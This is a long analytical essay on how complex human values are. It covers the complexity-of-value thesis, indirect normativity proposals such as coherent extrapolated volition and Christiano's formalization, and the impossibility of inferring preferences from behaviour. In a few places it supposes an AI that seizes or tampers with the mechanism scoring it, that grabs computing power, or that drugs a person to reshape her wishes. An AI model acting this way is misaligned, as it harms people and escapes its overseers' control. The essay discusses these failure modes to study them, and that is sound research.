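Much of modern commerce relies on secure generators, but nobody has proved that they exist. Lu and Oliveira describe a result by Yanyi Liu and Rafael Pass that connects this question to time-bounded complexity. Most cryptography needs one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Liu and Pass showed that these functions exist if and only if K^t(x) is hard to estimate for typical random strings, where t is a fixed polynomial time limit. So if cryptography works, no fast general method can reliably tell whether a short, fast program produced a given piece of data.

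So a short generator of human values could exist even though moral philosophers have failed to find a compact rule, because its output might contain no sign of it that they could use. But the result covers strings in general, and it doesn't follow that human values are among the difficult ones. Cryptographers design their generators to hide the seed, whereas evolution involved no such design, and parts of the generator do show in its output. Hunger, fear of heights and affection for babies all point to drives that researchers can investigate.

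Blind search is infeasible. Byrnes guessed that the human reward function would take a hundred lines of pseudocode, which comes to about 32,000 bits. Searching all programs of that length would take on the order of 2³²⁰⁰⁰ steps, a number with more than 9,600 digits. A better search makes small changes to a program, keeps the improvements and repeats, as evolution and neural network training do.

Cotra estimates how much computation such a search would take. She supposes that researchers train a model with about as many adjustable numbers as the genome has bytes, and that they unpack those numbers into something that uses as much computation as a brain. Her median estimate is 3 × 10³³ operations, which would take about a million years on the assumed computer. That is far less computation than evolution used and about three billion times as much as one lifetime uses. She doubts that researchers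 could soon design such a model, because it would need to use each number about a million times more often than ordinary networks do. She thinks they would first have to learn how the genome codes for the brain, or invent an equally good code, and that even then the usual training methods might not find the right numbers.

Her target is again general ability. A search for human values would need a test that tells good candidates from bad ones. Levin's method assumes that the searcher can recognise the answer, which is easy with a prime number. It is also easy in chess, where the rules determine who won, so AlphaZero could score its own 44 million games without asking anyone. There is no such score for a candidate generator of human values. Somebody would have to run it, perhaps for the equivalent of a childhood, and then judge whether the result cares about the right things.

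Unlike a codebreaker who sees only the output, researchers can also study the mechanism that produces human values. The genome is public, and neuroscientists can stimulate cells in the hypothalamus and watch what an animal does. If the inborn part of human values has as short a description as Byrnes guesses, researchers may piece it together by experiment without searching through programs. That would take years of laboratory work, which these operation counts don't estimate.

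## How the complexity claim should be read

Wentworth estimated that the inborn generators of human values are fairly simple. When someone asked whether this contradicted the complexity-of-value thesis, he said it didn't and that he agreed with the thesis. He could hold both views because "human values are complex" can mean several things, depending on which kinds of description the speaker wants to rule out.

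### Four readings

On the unrestricted reading, which is a claim about Kolmogorov complexity, no short program outputs human values, however long it runs. On the object-level reading, no short, direct statement of what is valuable is correct, although a short program might still produce human values indirectly, for instance by growing a person. On the time-limited reading, no short program outputs human values within a feasible number of steps. On the practical reading, there may be short descriptions that work, but none that developers could reliably know to be right, run on the computers they have, and accept morally.

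Let P be the set of descriptions that a reading allows, and write

$$K_P(V) = \min\{|p| : p \in P,\ p \text{ yields } V\}.$$

Removing descriptions from P can't lower this minimum. So if the unrestricted reading is true, the other three are too, but evidence for one of those three doesn't establish the unrestricted reading.

All four also need a standard for "short". In Arbital, Yudkowsky says that Frankena's list won't fit in one page of Python. A page of 50 lines with 80 characters each holds 32,000 bits, so by that standard the thesis would hold even if the shortest description were only 50,000 bits long, smaller than most photographs on a phone.

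### The argument from simple physics

The main argument against the unrestricted reading is that physics generates everything, including people. A comment on *Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck*, a post about how machines might infer values from behaviour, makes this argument. The commenter doesn't think human values are particularly simple, because the brain learns them from a lot of complicated data. But the commenter adds that with unlimited computation, a few bits would be enough to describe them, since very simple physical laws ultimately generated both the data and the brain's reward function.

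To see how many bits this would take, imagine a program that simulates the universe from its beginning, goes to a place where there is a person, and reads off what that person values. Its length gives an upper bound:

$$K(V) \le K(\text{laws and starting state}) + K(\text{address}) + K(\text{reader}) + c.$$

Yudkowsky's placeholder for the laws of physics was 500 bits. If the universe is deterministic, the address of one particular person is short too. The observable universe has a volume of about 4 × 10⁸⁰ cubic metres, so 268 bits are enough to number every cubic metre in it. The Earth moves quickly, so the program also needs the time to within about ten microseconds, which takes another 75 bits. The total is 343 bits, about as many as a 43-letter phrase.

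Yudkowsky thinks that singling out the Earth takes a lot of information, and quantum mechanics could explain why. In the usual account, the laws and the starting state determine only the probabilities for many events. A program that reproduces our history must then contain the outcomes or, if every outcome occurs in some branch, directions to our branch. Each event with two equally likely outcomes adds a bit. If a million such events shaped human motives, for example by causing particular mutations, directions to our history would take a million bits rather than 343.

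But the program doesn't have to find us, only some people with typical human values. Suppose that a fraction f of the places, times and branches contain such people, scattered without any pattern. The program will come across one after about 1/f attempts, so the address takes about

$$\log_2(1/f)$$

bits. For the address alone to outgrow a page of Python, such people would have to be rarer than about one in 10⁹⁶⁰⁰.

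Nobody knows f, because we would find ourselves on a planet with intelligent life however rare such planets were. The other terms in the bound are uncertain too. Physicists have no confirmed theory that unites gravity with quantum mechanics, and they don't know the exact starting state of the universe. The reader may be the longest part, because it has to recognise a brain among simulated particles and turn it into a ranking of outcomes. It could question the simulated person instead, but then it would have to translate every outcome into something that person could see or hear.

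An address is also useless without a list to look it up in. Linguists at Language Log point out that 47 bits can pick one set of attitudes and practices from a list of nearly 141 trillion, but only if somebody has stored the list separately. The program above has no stored list, so it rebuilds the list by simulation. Simulating a single growing child atom by atom would take about 4 × 10⁵¹ operations, and this program has to simulate everything else as well.

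The argument casts doubt on the unrestricted reading but does not refute it, because nobody can produce the short program. Defenders of that reading cannot settle the question either, because Chaitin's theorem limits proofs that no short program exists.

### What Yudkowsky's thesis requires

Yudkowsky sometimes states his thesis without restriction. He writes in one Arbital summary that the things we want AIs to want "are complicated in the Kolmogorov-complexity sense". His formal truth condition is much narrower. The thesis is true if, "relative to viable and acceptable real-world methodologies for AI development", nobody can reliably know a specification of an AI's object-level preferences that has low algorithmic complexity and leads the AI to achieve enough of the possible value.

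In symbols, the thesis is that

$$\min\{|G| : G \in R,\ \text{value achieved by an AI with goal } G \ \ge\ \theta V_{\max}\}$$

is large. Here R is the set of object-level goals that developers could reliably identify and acceptably use, V_max is the most value that could be achieved, and θ is the share of it that counts as enough. Yudkowsky mentions 90%, and even 20%, as possible shares. G doesn't have to describe human values, because it only has to lead to good results. It does have to be a goal that developers have reason to trust. Next week's winning lottery number is short, but knowing that it's short doesn't help anyone buy the right ticket.

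R changes as methods improve, so Yudkowsky's thesis could be true in one decade and false in the next, for example if neuroscientists worked out the innate reward function and found a quick way to test a copy of it. Kolmogorov complexity, by contrast, is a fixed property of an object, up to the choice of language.

The restriction to object-level preferences excludes what Yudkowsky calls "meta" solutions. A reader of the entry guessed that he meant an AI that repeatedly consults a model of a human, copied neuron by neuron or molecule by molecule. A reply gives the term a broader meaning that includes coherent extrapolated volition, roughly the proposal that an AI should do what people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly. It also includes an AI that asks about ambiguities in its labelled examples, and one that models its users' minds to do what they mean. In each case the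 AI works out its goal from people instead of having it written in beforehand.

The thesis can therefore be true even if there is a simple way to build a good AI. Yudkowsky infers from it that developers will need such indirect methods. He separately says that nobody currently knows a simple rule for deriving humans' true values from observations of them.

### A hundred billion discarded races

Yudkowsky also discusses a hypothetical program that would refute the unrestricted reading, a Turing machine with perhaps 100 states that picks out human values by rerunning entire evolutionary histories. It would create a hundred billion sapient races and discard all but one that turned out fairly similar to humanity. If the machine uses two symbols, its instruction table has 200 entries with 404 options each, so it takes about 1,700 bits to write down, roughly a third of the length of Frankena's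 list.

He doesn't count this as a solution, because the machine would need an unrealistic amount of computing power and would commit an unacceptable amount of "mindcrime", his word for wronging conscious beings that exist only inside a computation. If each race had a hundred billion members, roughly the number of humans born so far, the search would involve 10²² lives. Many of these people would presumably go through famine, disease and war, and nearly all the races would end when the program rejected them as not human enough.

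Faster computers would not remove this objection, because someone with unlimited computing power would still have to decide whether running the machine was right. The practical reading therefore excludes some programs that the time-limited reading would allow if computers were fast enough.

The seriousness of the objection depends on whether simulated people would be conscious, which some philosophers deny, and on whether creating them would wrong them, since many might be glad to have lived. A developer could avoid destroying the rejected races by letting them continue, but their histories would still contain suffering. A developer who knew in advance which race to create could avoid most of the harm. Specifying that race's number in the sequence would take only 37 bits, but the obvious way to learn the number is to run the search.

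The example also shows that Yudkowsky uses "object-level" more loosely than it first appears. If he considered growing people and reading off their values a "meta" solution, he would already have excluded the machine and wouldn't need to object to the resources it requires. He seems to treat the preferences it prints as object-level, however it arrived at them. On the object-level reading defined above, the machine is irrelevant because its table of instructions doesn't directly state that anything is good.

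### Does the exact length matter?

Another reader of the entry doubts that degrees of complexity are worth arguing about. For this reader, the question is whether people want something so simple, and are so sure of it, that they would irrevocably commit to one specification in the near future. The reader thinks they obviously would not, even if everyone were certain that they wanted only as much diamond as possible.

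The reply to this reader was that the degree affects which AI developers should build. If only humanity's long-term future is hard to specify, and simple rules can distinguish good outcomes from catastrophes in ordinary tasks, developers could begin with an AI that carries out limited requests. But if they can't specify "paint all the cars pink" without risking galaxies full of pink cars, or say what an AI should do when somebody presses the pause button, even the limited AI is dangerous. The reply is persuasive, but it depends on which tasks need a long description, and developers couldn't work that out from a single figure for the complexity of all human values.

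### Values and their generators

Wentworth reconciles his estimate with the thesis by distinguishing human values from whatever generates them. The generators take in a lot of data from the world and turn it into values, so the values can be complex even if the generators are simple. In the notation used earlier, K(V | data) can be small while K(V) is large.

This is consistent only if the data are complex, because a short generator can't produce complex output from simple data. Given unlimited time, a program might derive the data from the laws of physics and an address specifying where to find them in the universe, and then the values would be simple too. Wentworth's position is therefore safest when complexity is defined with a limit on the program's running time. No feasible program can reconstruct a human upbringing by starting from the beginning of the universe, so somebody has to record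 one or provide one.

An AI couldn't use even a correct generator directly to make decisions, because the AI has to compare outcomes and a genome doesn't rank them. Someone would first have to run the generator or find a quicker way to predict its results.

### What an AI must want

Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007) is a parable about the Outcome Pump, a fictional device that tries to bring about whatever conditions its user specifies. In May 2024 he added a note complaining that people were misrepresenting the essay as proof that he and his colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had once expected a superintelligence to have great difficulty understanding or predicting human values. He calls this obviously false and points out that the essay's example doesn't include an AI. He says the essay is about the algorithmic complexity of human values, which matters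 because it affects the complexity of what one has to get a superintelligence to want.

An AI that predicts people well must contain a lot of information about their values, but it can learn this by observation. Experience doesn't correct a wrong goal in the same way, so developers have to make sure that the AI pursues human values and doesn't just know about them.

Matthew Barnett, who had criticised some of Yudkowsky's ideas the year before, replied that he had never attributed the view about prediction to Yudkowsky. Barnett's argument is about a legible function that takes in a state of the world and reliably returns how good it is. If developers had one, he says, they would only have to get the AI to care about it, and a pointer to the function is simple.

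Yudkowsky answered that even a perfect black box of this kind wouldn't change the complexity of what has to go into the AI, and that nobody has a way of getting an AI to point at anything. The function also has to exist physically. If it is a person pressing a button, the AI may find that it can get the same result by drugging the person or building a robot to seize the button. Barnett is more optimistic about keeping the supervisor in control, partly because he thinks judging an answer is usually easier than producing one.

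Barnett and Yudkowsky are partly talking about different quantities. If F is Barnett's function, K(V | F) is close to zero, while K(V) is unchanged. Whether developers have to deal with K(V) or K(V | F) depends on whether they can give an AI a goal that refers to F without the AI coming to want control of whatever computes F. Yudkowsky has a real objection here, but it would apply just as well if human values were simple.

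### Four descriptions compared

The table shows whether each of four proposed descriptions would refute the complexity claim on each reading. To refute it, a description must be short, yield human values, and be of the kind that the reading allows.

| Description | Unrestricted | Object-level | Time-limited | Practical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Maximise pleasure" | No, it yields the wrong values | No, it is a direct statement of the wrong values | No, it yields the wrong values | No, it yields the wrong values |
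| A genome plus a childhood | Only if both have short descriptions | No, it doesn't state what is good | Perhaps, if growth has a shortcut and a short description of the childhood is enough | Not yet, because nobody has the full generator or a quick test of the result |
| A rerun of evolution | Yes, if a short test can recognise a humanlike race | No, it doesn't state what is good | No, it takes about 10⁴¹ operations | No, it is too slow and may wrong the people in it |
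| "What people would endorse" | Only if a short program can also find or produce the people | No, it refers to people | Unknown, because nobody has written it as a program | Unknown, and Yudkowsky's condition sets it aside as "meta" |

The genome is the hardest to classify because "short" can mean very different things. It is 6.2 billion bits long, about 200,000 times as long as a page of Python, so critics have to rely on the much smaller part that bears on values. Byrnes guesses that the steering part of the brain would take thousands of lines of pseudocode, which would still fill dozens of pages. The program also has to include a person's childhood.

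### Where writers change readings

Most of Yudkowsky's evidence supports the object-level reading. His freedom and happiness test, the failures of Bentham and Schmidhuber, and the conversation about worthwhile happiness all concern direct statements of what is good. He describes the point of *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* similarly, as the claim that one can't specify what one wants with "crisp physical predicates". The evidence for this reading is good, since careful people have long tried to state directly what is good and others have found counterexamples.

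Some writers mistakenly treat these failures as a measure of Kolmogorov complexity. In the discussion under EY's note, one participant sets out the argument that because attempts to specify what you want by hand will fail, what you want must be algorithmically complex. This doesn't follow on the unrestricted reading. The digits of pi, for example, look random, but a short program can generate them.

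According to the same argument, training, or whatever process produces an AI's values, is less likely to produce complicated goals than simple ones. Human values are complicated, and developers don't know how to steer the process towards a specific goal, so the AI probably won't share those values. Another participant objects that complexity contributes almost nothing here. If human values take N bits to describe and the process picks blindly, the chance of getting them is around 2⁻ᴺ. At 100 bits this is less than one in 10³⁰, so the AI would very probably have the wrong values even if ours were simple.

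Complexity does matter if developers can steer the process to some extent, as the objector concedes. Suppose they can settle B of the N bits. The chance is then about

$$2^{-(N-B)},$$

so with B = 500 they could reliably get a goal of 500 bits but would have almost no hope of getting one of 10,000. This version of the argument is sound as far as it goes, but the length in it is the length of goals that training can actually produce. An AI can't pursue a goal that takes longer than the age of the universe to evaluate. The argument therefore needs the time-limited reading, which the failure of handwritten rules doesn't establish.

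Critics of the thesis also switch between readings, usually by treating a short description that relies on something else as if it were complete. The genome argument does this when it omits the environment. *Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck* argues for a different kind of simplicity, based on how many features of the world human values depend on. The post uses a formula by the computer scientists Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng for how many demonstrations a learner needs to match an expert's performance. With 1,000 features and decisions that look about 100 steps ahead, the learner needs at least 20 billion demonstrations. With ten features, it needs about 200 times fewer. The post suggests that evolution forced human motives through a few narrow channels, which would make them much easier to learn.

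A reader supports this with research on emergent misalignment, in which models trained to write bad code also begin to give false medical advice and support Hitler. One or a few directions in a model's internal activity often control the change, so the reader infers that morality takes up a very small part of the model. The commenter who made the argument from physics replies that this doesn't mean morality has a short description, because the direction relies on everything the model already understands about goodness. A model probably has one direction for "elephant" too, but nobody could use a single 16-bit number to explain elephants to an alien who had never heard of them.

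The first reader accepts much of this and suggests a better measure. Some of these models have only 8 billion adjustable numbers, stored at one byte each, so a decent approximation of goodness fits in 8 GB along with everything else the model has learned. That is 64 billion bits, about ten times the size of the genome and far below the 10¹⁵ bits or more in a record of an adult brain. Because such models run quickly, this figure is an upper bound under the time-limited reading. This does not settle whether the approximation is good enough.

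The time-limited reading remains open, and the gap between a page of Python and 64 billion bits is very large. The practical reading is well supported for direct statements of value and for reruns of evolution, and for now it also holds for growing values from a genome. It is least certain for short descriptions that refer to people, which Yudkowsky left out of his thesis.

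## Defining values by pointing to people

Yudkowsky's complexity thesis doesn't cover goals such as "do what these people would want". Such a goal refers to people's values without stating what is good or growing a person whose values a developer could then study. Similarly, the phrase "the number in Anna's passport" picks out a number even for someone who doesn't know any of its digits. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls specifying a goal this way indirect normativity. The EA Forum's *Indirect normativity* gives the example of a goal that refers to what a rational agent would value under ideal conditions.

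Defining values by pointing to people is attractive because nobody has to complete a list of values. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) imagines programmers giving an AI rough copies of ten of 245 human drives. The AI would disregard the other 235 and might keep people safe by taking away their freedom. A goal that refers to people's wishes covers all 245, including any that psychologists haven't noticed.

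### Coherent extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky starts with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is there, when it is in box B. A helper who knows this and gives him box A has done what Fred said without helping him. Fred wants box B in the sense that he would choose it if he knew where the diamond was, and Yudkowsky calls this sense of wanting "volition".

To act on Fred's volition, an AI needs a procedure for working it out, which Yudkowsky calls a dynamic. The dynamic takes what the AI knows about Fred, perhaps a complete record of his brain, and what it knows about the world, and returns what Fred would want. Calling the output Fred's volition doesn't make it so, since someone could replace Fred with a potted plant, interpret the waving of its leaves and give the result the same name. The difficulty is specifying which changes to Fred still leave the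 answer his.

Yudkowsky proposes that the AI work out what people would wish if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and "had grown up farther together". He illustrates the third condition with Fred, who decides to kill Steve. Fred says that Steve is dangerous, but his brain shows that he hates Steve, believes hatred never justifies killing, and hopes to outgrow his hatred. With less hatred, Fred would be horrified by the plan, so Yudkowsky doesn't count the killing as part of Fred's volition. He includes the fourth condition because people form their views by living and arguing with others, and a person who had reflected alone in a padded cell would be a poor guide.

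Three quantities indicate how much to trust the result. Spread is how unpredictable it is. Muddle is how much it contradicts itself, as when Fred would refuse a banana if he had one and complain if he didn't. Distance is how hard the result would be to explain to Fred as he is now.

The AI then looks for agreement among people. A strong, clear wish of 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, muddled wish of 60%, and preventing something should take less agreement than bringing about something specific. For example, if people's distant future selves would probably value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody alive could follow, Yudkowsky thinks this is a good reason to stop anyone from destroying cheesecakes but a poor reason to fill people's lives with them. If the predictions become too chaotic, the AI should stop and call a programmer instead of guessing.

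He meant this as a starting point. The joint volition could replace the whole procedure with something people liked better, so the programmers would need only a first version good enough to identify that replacement. Before he finished the essay, he decided that the rules for weighing agreement might not belong in the first version, because it is very hard to reach a compromise that removes a rule demanding compromise.

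Yudkowsky's one-sentence definition of coherent extrapolated volition has about 340 characters, or 2,700 bits, roughly half the length of Frankena's list. Like the list, it is short only for readers who already understand people. Yudkowsky calls the sentence poetic and thinks nobody could write the process it describes as an ordinary program, so he expects developers to teach it to a generally intelligent AI. The proposal also needs people's extrapolated wishes to agree substantially, the kind of convergence that Carlsmith calls undefended. Arbital's later entry, *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, recommends the goal only to developers who are extremely confident they can get an AI to pursue complicated targets.

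### A person, a computer and a number

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, tried to supply the missing precision in *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012). The paper offers what he believed to be the first precise goal that would not obviously lead to terrible results if an AI pursued it without restrictions, though he didn't consider it an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI. His short summary, *Formalizing value extrapolation*, describes the idea as taking an emulation of a human brain, putting it in a hypothetical environment with powerful resources, and adopting whatever values it eventually decides on.

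The definition has three parts, H, T and U. H is a mathematical description of one person's brain, which takes in whatever the person sees and returns what they do. Nobody can write H directly, so the definition includes recordings d of the person's brain and specifies an exhaustive search for a model that explains them. One way to write this is

$$H = \text{the shortest program } M \text{ that reproduces } d.$$

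T is an ideal computer with unlimited time and memory. It is easy to define exactly, and a specification of the language Python with unlimited memory would do. The definition then puts the person at T's keyboard. H reads what T displays and types a reply, T responds, and the exchange continues until the person submits a number:

$$U = \text{the number that } H \text{ submits after working with } T.$$

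The AI's goal is to maximize U. It can influence U because the person could use T to simulate the AI, watch how it reasons, and submit a higher number if it behaves well.

The ideal deliberation is whatever the person chooses to do before submitting the number. They could build a pleasant place to live, create copies of themselves or other people as colleagues, simulate worlds like the Earth, and study ethics for a million years. The definition depends only on what would happen, so none of this has to take place, just as the rules of chess determine the value of a position that nobody has analysed.

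Apart from the recordings, the definition might fill a few pages. If d took up one gigabyte, or 8 billion bits, it would be slightly larger than the genome. Yet no computer could evaluate U. Just listing all programs of that length would take a number of steps with 2.4 billion digits, and no program can in general do the search exactly, for the same reason that none can compute K. T also has no time limit.

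### Reasoning about U without computing it

Christiano's AI would have to reason about U the way mathematicians reason about numbers they can't compute. "The last digit of the number of primes below 10¹⁰⁰⁰" is a short and exact description, but no known method could find that digit in a feasible amount of time. Mathematicians still know from the prime number theorem that there are about 4.3 × 10⁹⁹⁶ such primes. Similarly, an AI might be unable to compute U but be almost certain that torturing people would lower it, since hardly anyone would approve of torture after reflecting for a million years.

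A critic in the discussion of *Formalizing value extrapolation* asks where this certainty would come from. Suppose the definition contained not the recordings but a cryptographic hash of them, a kind of fingerprint from which nobody can feasibly recover the original file. If the hash were long enough to identify the recordings uniquely, the definition could begin with a search for the matching file, and U would be exactly the same number. But an AI that couldn't break the hash would learn nothing from the definition about the person, and so nothing about torture. Another participant replies that the AI could copy the models people have of one another, or just ask people. The critic wonders what the AI would ask, since nobody has a formal definition of "torture".

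The objection shows that two definitions of the same number can differ greatly in how useful they are to an AI. The reply is stronger if the AI has already learned a lot about people, as one trained on human writing would have, but then the AI's understanding comes from its training, not from the definition.

The AI would also be acting before it understood U well. One participant worries that it might consume the universe to get computing power. Another replies that an AI smart enough to see that it should take control could also see that it should do so harmlessly. This seems too optimistic, because more computing power is useful for almost any U, while avoiding harm requires some knowledge of the particular U.

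Other objections concern the person in the hypothetical. Someone shut in a box with a moral question might become resentful or mentally ill, and answer out of spite. Christiano replies that a person with unlimited computing power could start by creating a pleasant environment and a community. His critics point out that this person would have to build the community alone, resist the temptation to spend eternity on pleasure, and keep their own values from drifting. Christiano says that learning he was in a hypothetical would change his view of how much hypothetical people matter. If people's values are partly selfish, the emulated person might decide that the AI should serve emulated people instead of living ones.

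The person could also start a computation that never ends and so never submit a number. A limit of a million years on each computation would usually prevent this, but Christiano wants the person to be able to run computations of any length. He says that nobody should want to run an AI with this goal, but it has the advantage that critics can state exactly what is wrong with it.

### Picking out a person

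The search for H may return a program that simulates a whole universe instead of one that models only the person. Christiano (2011), in *Hazards for formal specifications*, observes that if a deterministic universe has a short description, the best specification of someone's behaviour will consist mainly of that description. With Yudkowsky's placeholder of 500 bits for physics and the 343 bits calculated earlier for a person's location, such a program would be far shorter than any model of a brain. It would reproduce what the person did, but the simulated person would be on the simulated Earth, with no keyboard connected to T. The search might also return a program describing someone with far greater resources who is simulating the person and who could then influence the number H submits.

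Penalizing running time as Levin does would hardly help. Even if simulating the universe took 10²⁰⁰ steps, the penalty would add only about 665 bits. A hard limit on steps would exclude programs that simulate the universe, but it wouldn't guarantee that the shortest remaining program behaved as the person would at T's keyboard, because the recordings contain nothing like that situation.

MetaEthical.AI, a later formal proposal, looks for more structure in the brain by trying to identify its decision algorithm, including the parts that decide what to value and how to decide. According to *25 Min Talk on MetaEthical.AI with Questions from Stuart Armstrong*, it gives meaning to the brain's states by starting with sense data that refer to their own occurrence and building up from them with logical and causal combinations. *New metaethical AI summary and Q and A at UC Berkeley* defines the result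 as the utility function (a numerical ranking of outcomes) that the brain's algorithm would reach if it made better decisions and avoided "unrelated distortions of value". A questioner asks how to measure which distortions are unrelated. The reply is that better decisions are those that best satisfy the person's higher-order preferences, which are about what to value and how to decide. The proposal therefore depends on a particular theory of what values are. One commenter likes Christiano's design partly because it assumes less about the nature of ethics.

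An AI that refers to people through its own concepts has a different problem, because its concepts may change. Stuart Armstrong discusses this in the AXRP podcast episode *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022). Physicists had to decide what "mass" meant once they accepted special relativity, and a program that recognises hot dogs may meet a new combination of sausage and bread. An AI told to serve people may meet an emulated brain, or a human who has replaced half of their brain. Its training examples contained only ordinary humans, so they don't determine whether these count as people. Christiano's definition avoids part of the problem by using one fixed, present-day brain. When a commenter asked whether that brain would become outdated as humans modified themselves, the answer was that the emulated person could simulate the modified minds too.

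### Wants and mistakes

Once an AI has found the right person, it needs a rule for inferring what that person wants from what they do. In a mailing-list message about his proposal, Yudkowsky notes that in the original mathematics of expected utility, "wanting is deduced from deciding". If someone's decisions satisfy certain consistency conditions, a utility function can summarise them. Human decisions often violate these conditions. Inverse reinforcement learning methods, which infer rewards from behaviour, usually assume that people choose the best option apart from random errors.

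Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what an AI could infer without that assumption. They describe a person's behaviour as a policy π, which gives the person's action in every situation. A reward function R scores actions, and a planner p turns a reward function into a policy, so that

$$p(R) = \pi.$$

The planner contains all the person's rationality and all their biases. The AI knows π perfectly and has to work out p and R.

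Suppose Rosa buys fruit in the morning, but eats cake at a party in the evening where both fruit and cake are on the table. Her friends think she wants to eat fruit but gives in to temptation. Each of the following pairs produces exactly this behavior.

| Planner-reward pair | Reward when shopping | Reward at the party | Planner's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended | fruit 1, cake 0 | fruit 1, cake 0 | Pick the higher reward, but take cake if it is on the table |
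| Rational | fruit 1, cake 0 | fruit 0, cake 1 | Pick the higher reward |
| Anti-rational | fruit −1, cake 0 | fruit 0, cake −1 | Pick the lower reward |
| Indifferent | fruit 0, cake 0 | fruit 0, cake 0 | Ignore the rewards, buy fruit and eat cake at parties |
| Intended, reversed | fruit −1, cake 0 | fruit −1, cake 0 | Pick the lower reward, but take cake if it is on the table |

An AI that accepted the intended pair would keep cake away from Rosa. With the rational pair it would leave her alone, and with the anti-rational pair it would try to give her cake in the morning and fruit in the evening. With the indifferent pair it would have no reason to do anything, and with the reversed intended pair it would keep fruit away from her. Watching Rosa for another year would not help the AI choose among the five pairs, because they all make the same predictions.

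This ambiguity is worse than those already known in inverse reinforcement learning. Adding a constant to every reward, or multiplying every reward by a positive number, leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. Other ambiguities disappear if the AI can watch a perfectly rational agent in enough different environments. But if the agent's rationality is unknown, any reward function fits any behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem to show that, whatever the AI does, its loss under some reward function is at least half the largest possible loss.

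The AI may also have a reason to change the person. Suppose it thinks there is a 99% chance that a drug would override Rosa's wishes and a 1% chance that she would really want what she did under its influence. Leaving her alone scores 1 on either theory, while drugging her scores 0 on the likely theory and 200 on the unlikely one. Drugging her has an expected score of 2, against 1 for leaving her alone, so the AI drugs her. Armstrong and Mindermann describe the general version of this bet, in which the AI also chooses her new wishes and can pick ones that are easy to satisfy.

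### Why short descriptions don't select the intended pair

A scientist who finds that many theories fit the data usually prefers the simplest, a rule called Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity and show that it doesn't solve the problem. Running any planner on its reward yields the policy, so for every pair that fits,

$$K(\pi) \le K(p, R) + c_1.$$

In the other direction, a program that prints the policy needs only a line or two more to print the indifferent pair, whose planner p_π always returns π:

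$$K(p_\pi, 0) \le K(\pi) + c_2.$$

Together these give K(p_π, 0) ≤ K(p, R) + c₁ + c₂, so no pair that fits Rosa's behaviour can be much simpler than the indifferent one. Similar arguments apply to the rational and anti-rational pairs. Reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward also takes only a line or two, which gives

$$|K(-p, -R) - K(p, R)| \le c_3.$$

Simplicity therefore can't distinguish what Rosa wants from its opposite. The result holds for languages that can express these operations briefly, so it doesn't cover a language designed with the intended pair built in.

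Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the intended pair is more complex than the others, because it must specify how far each choice departs from what the person wants. In one experiment, thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers changed what people were willing to pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. The intended pair has to include the size of each such bias. This part of the argument is weaker, because if the brain really has separate systems for wanting and planning, the shortest program for a person's behaviour might contain the intended pair, which would then be about as simple as the others. Even then, the AI could not identify the intended pair by simplicity alone.

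Some critics proposed different measures of simplicity. Adding running time, as in Levin's Kt, makes little difference, because the indifferent planner is about as fast as the policy. Limiting the complexity of the reward alone favours the indifferent pair, whose reward is always zero, while limiting the complexity of the planner alone favours the rational pair. Another proposal requires the planner and the reward to be about equally complex, but an AI could meet this requirement with a mixture that treats Rosa as indifferent when she shops and rational at parties, which is no closer to the truth.

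### What an AI has to assume

People routinely judge that their friends have made mistakes, and they often agree with each other about these judgments. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share beliefs about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational. They call these beliefs normative assumptions and say nobody could learn them from observation alone. They compare this to David Hume's argument that no description of how things are can by itself establish how they ought to be.

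Even a modest assumption can do a lot. Many methods assume noisy rationality, which means that the person chooses option a with a probability proportional to e^{βR(a)}, where a larger β means fewer errors. For two options, this gives

$$R(\text{fruit}) - R(\text{cake}) = \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{P(\text{fruit})}{P(\text{cake})}.$$

If Rosa buys fruit on 90% of her shopping trips, the difference is 2.2/β. As long as β is positive, the AI can tell that she prefers fruit without knowing β's value. If β is negative, the same purchases imply that she prefers cake. So the assumption that people tend to choose what they want excludes the sign-reversed pairs, and it takes only one bit to state.

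But noisy rationality handles systematic errors badly. If Rosa eats cake at 90% of parties, the formula implies that she wants cake at parties, and further observation only makes the AI more confident. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that some assumption weaker than noisy rationality but stronger than simplicity will be enough. They describe a promising early attempt by other researchers, in which a flexible model of the planner starts as noisily rational and then adjusts to fit a systematically irrational agent.

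A developer could also examine a person's internal decision procedure. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice holds a very strong poker hand that Bob can beat only with two particular cards. Bob has been betting confidently, and Alice calls, matching his bet. She may want to win money and think, from the cards, that Bob probably has the weaker hand. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and infer from his confidence that he has the stronger one. These exactly opposite rewards lead to the same action, but her decision procedure would distinguish them, since she calls when her estimated chance of winning is above half in the first case and below half in the second.

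This works only if the quantity in Alice's head is her estimate of her chance of winning. Brains don't come with labels as code does, and even the labels in code may be misleading. Neuroscientists can sometimes work out by experiment what brain activity means, as they have for cells that make an animal eat. But interpreting a pattern of activity still requires some assumption about what it is for.

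### The price of a short reference

For a definition by reference, an upper bound on the complexity of human values is

$$K(\text{values}) \le K(\text{reference to people}) + K(\text{rule for extracting values}) + c.$$

A definition that points to people doesn't have to describe friendship, fairness and the other goods directly, and the reference to people can be short if the computation has no time limit. How much shorter this makes the whole definition depends on the rule for deciding which choices are mistakes. If Rosa faced 1,000 kinds of situation, and the rule had to specify separately for each whether her choice was a mistake, it would take 1,000 bits. A rule that she is mistaken whenever something tempting is within reach might cover most of them in one line.

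Armstrong and Mindermann give reasons to expect a long rule. Americans and Indians explain the same behaviour in systematically different ways. People disagree about the rational choice in the Allais paradox, a puzzle about gambles, and some change their minds after hearing an argument. Even the order of questions in a survey can affect what people say they value. A complete rule would have to settle all such cases.

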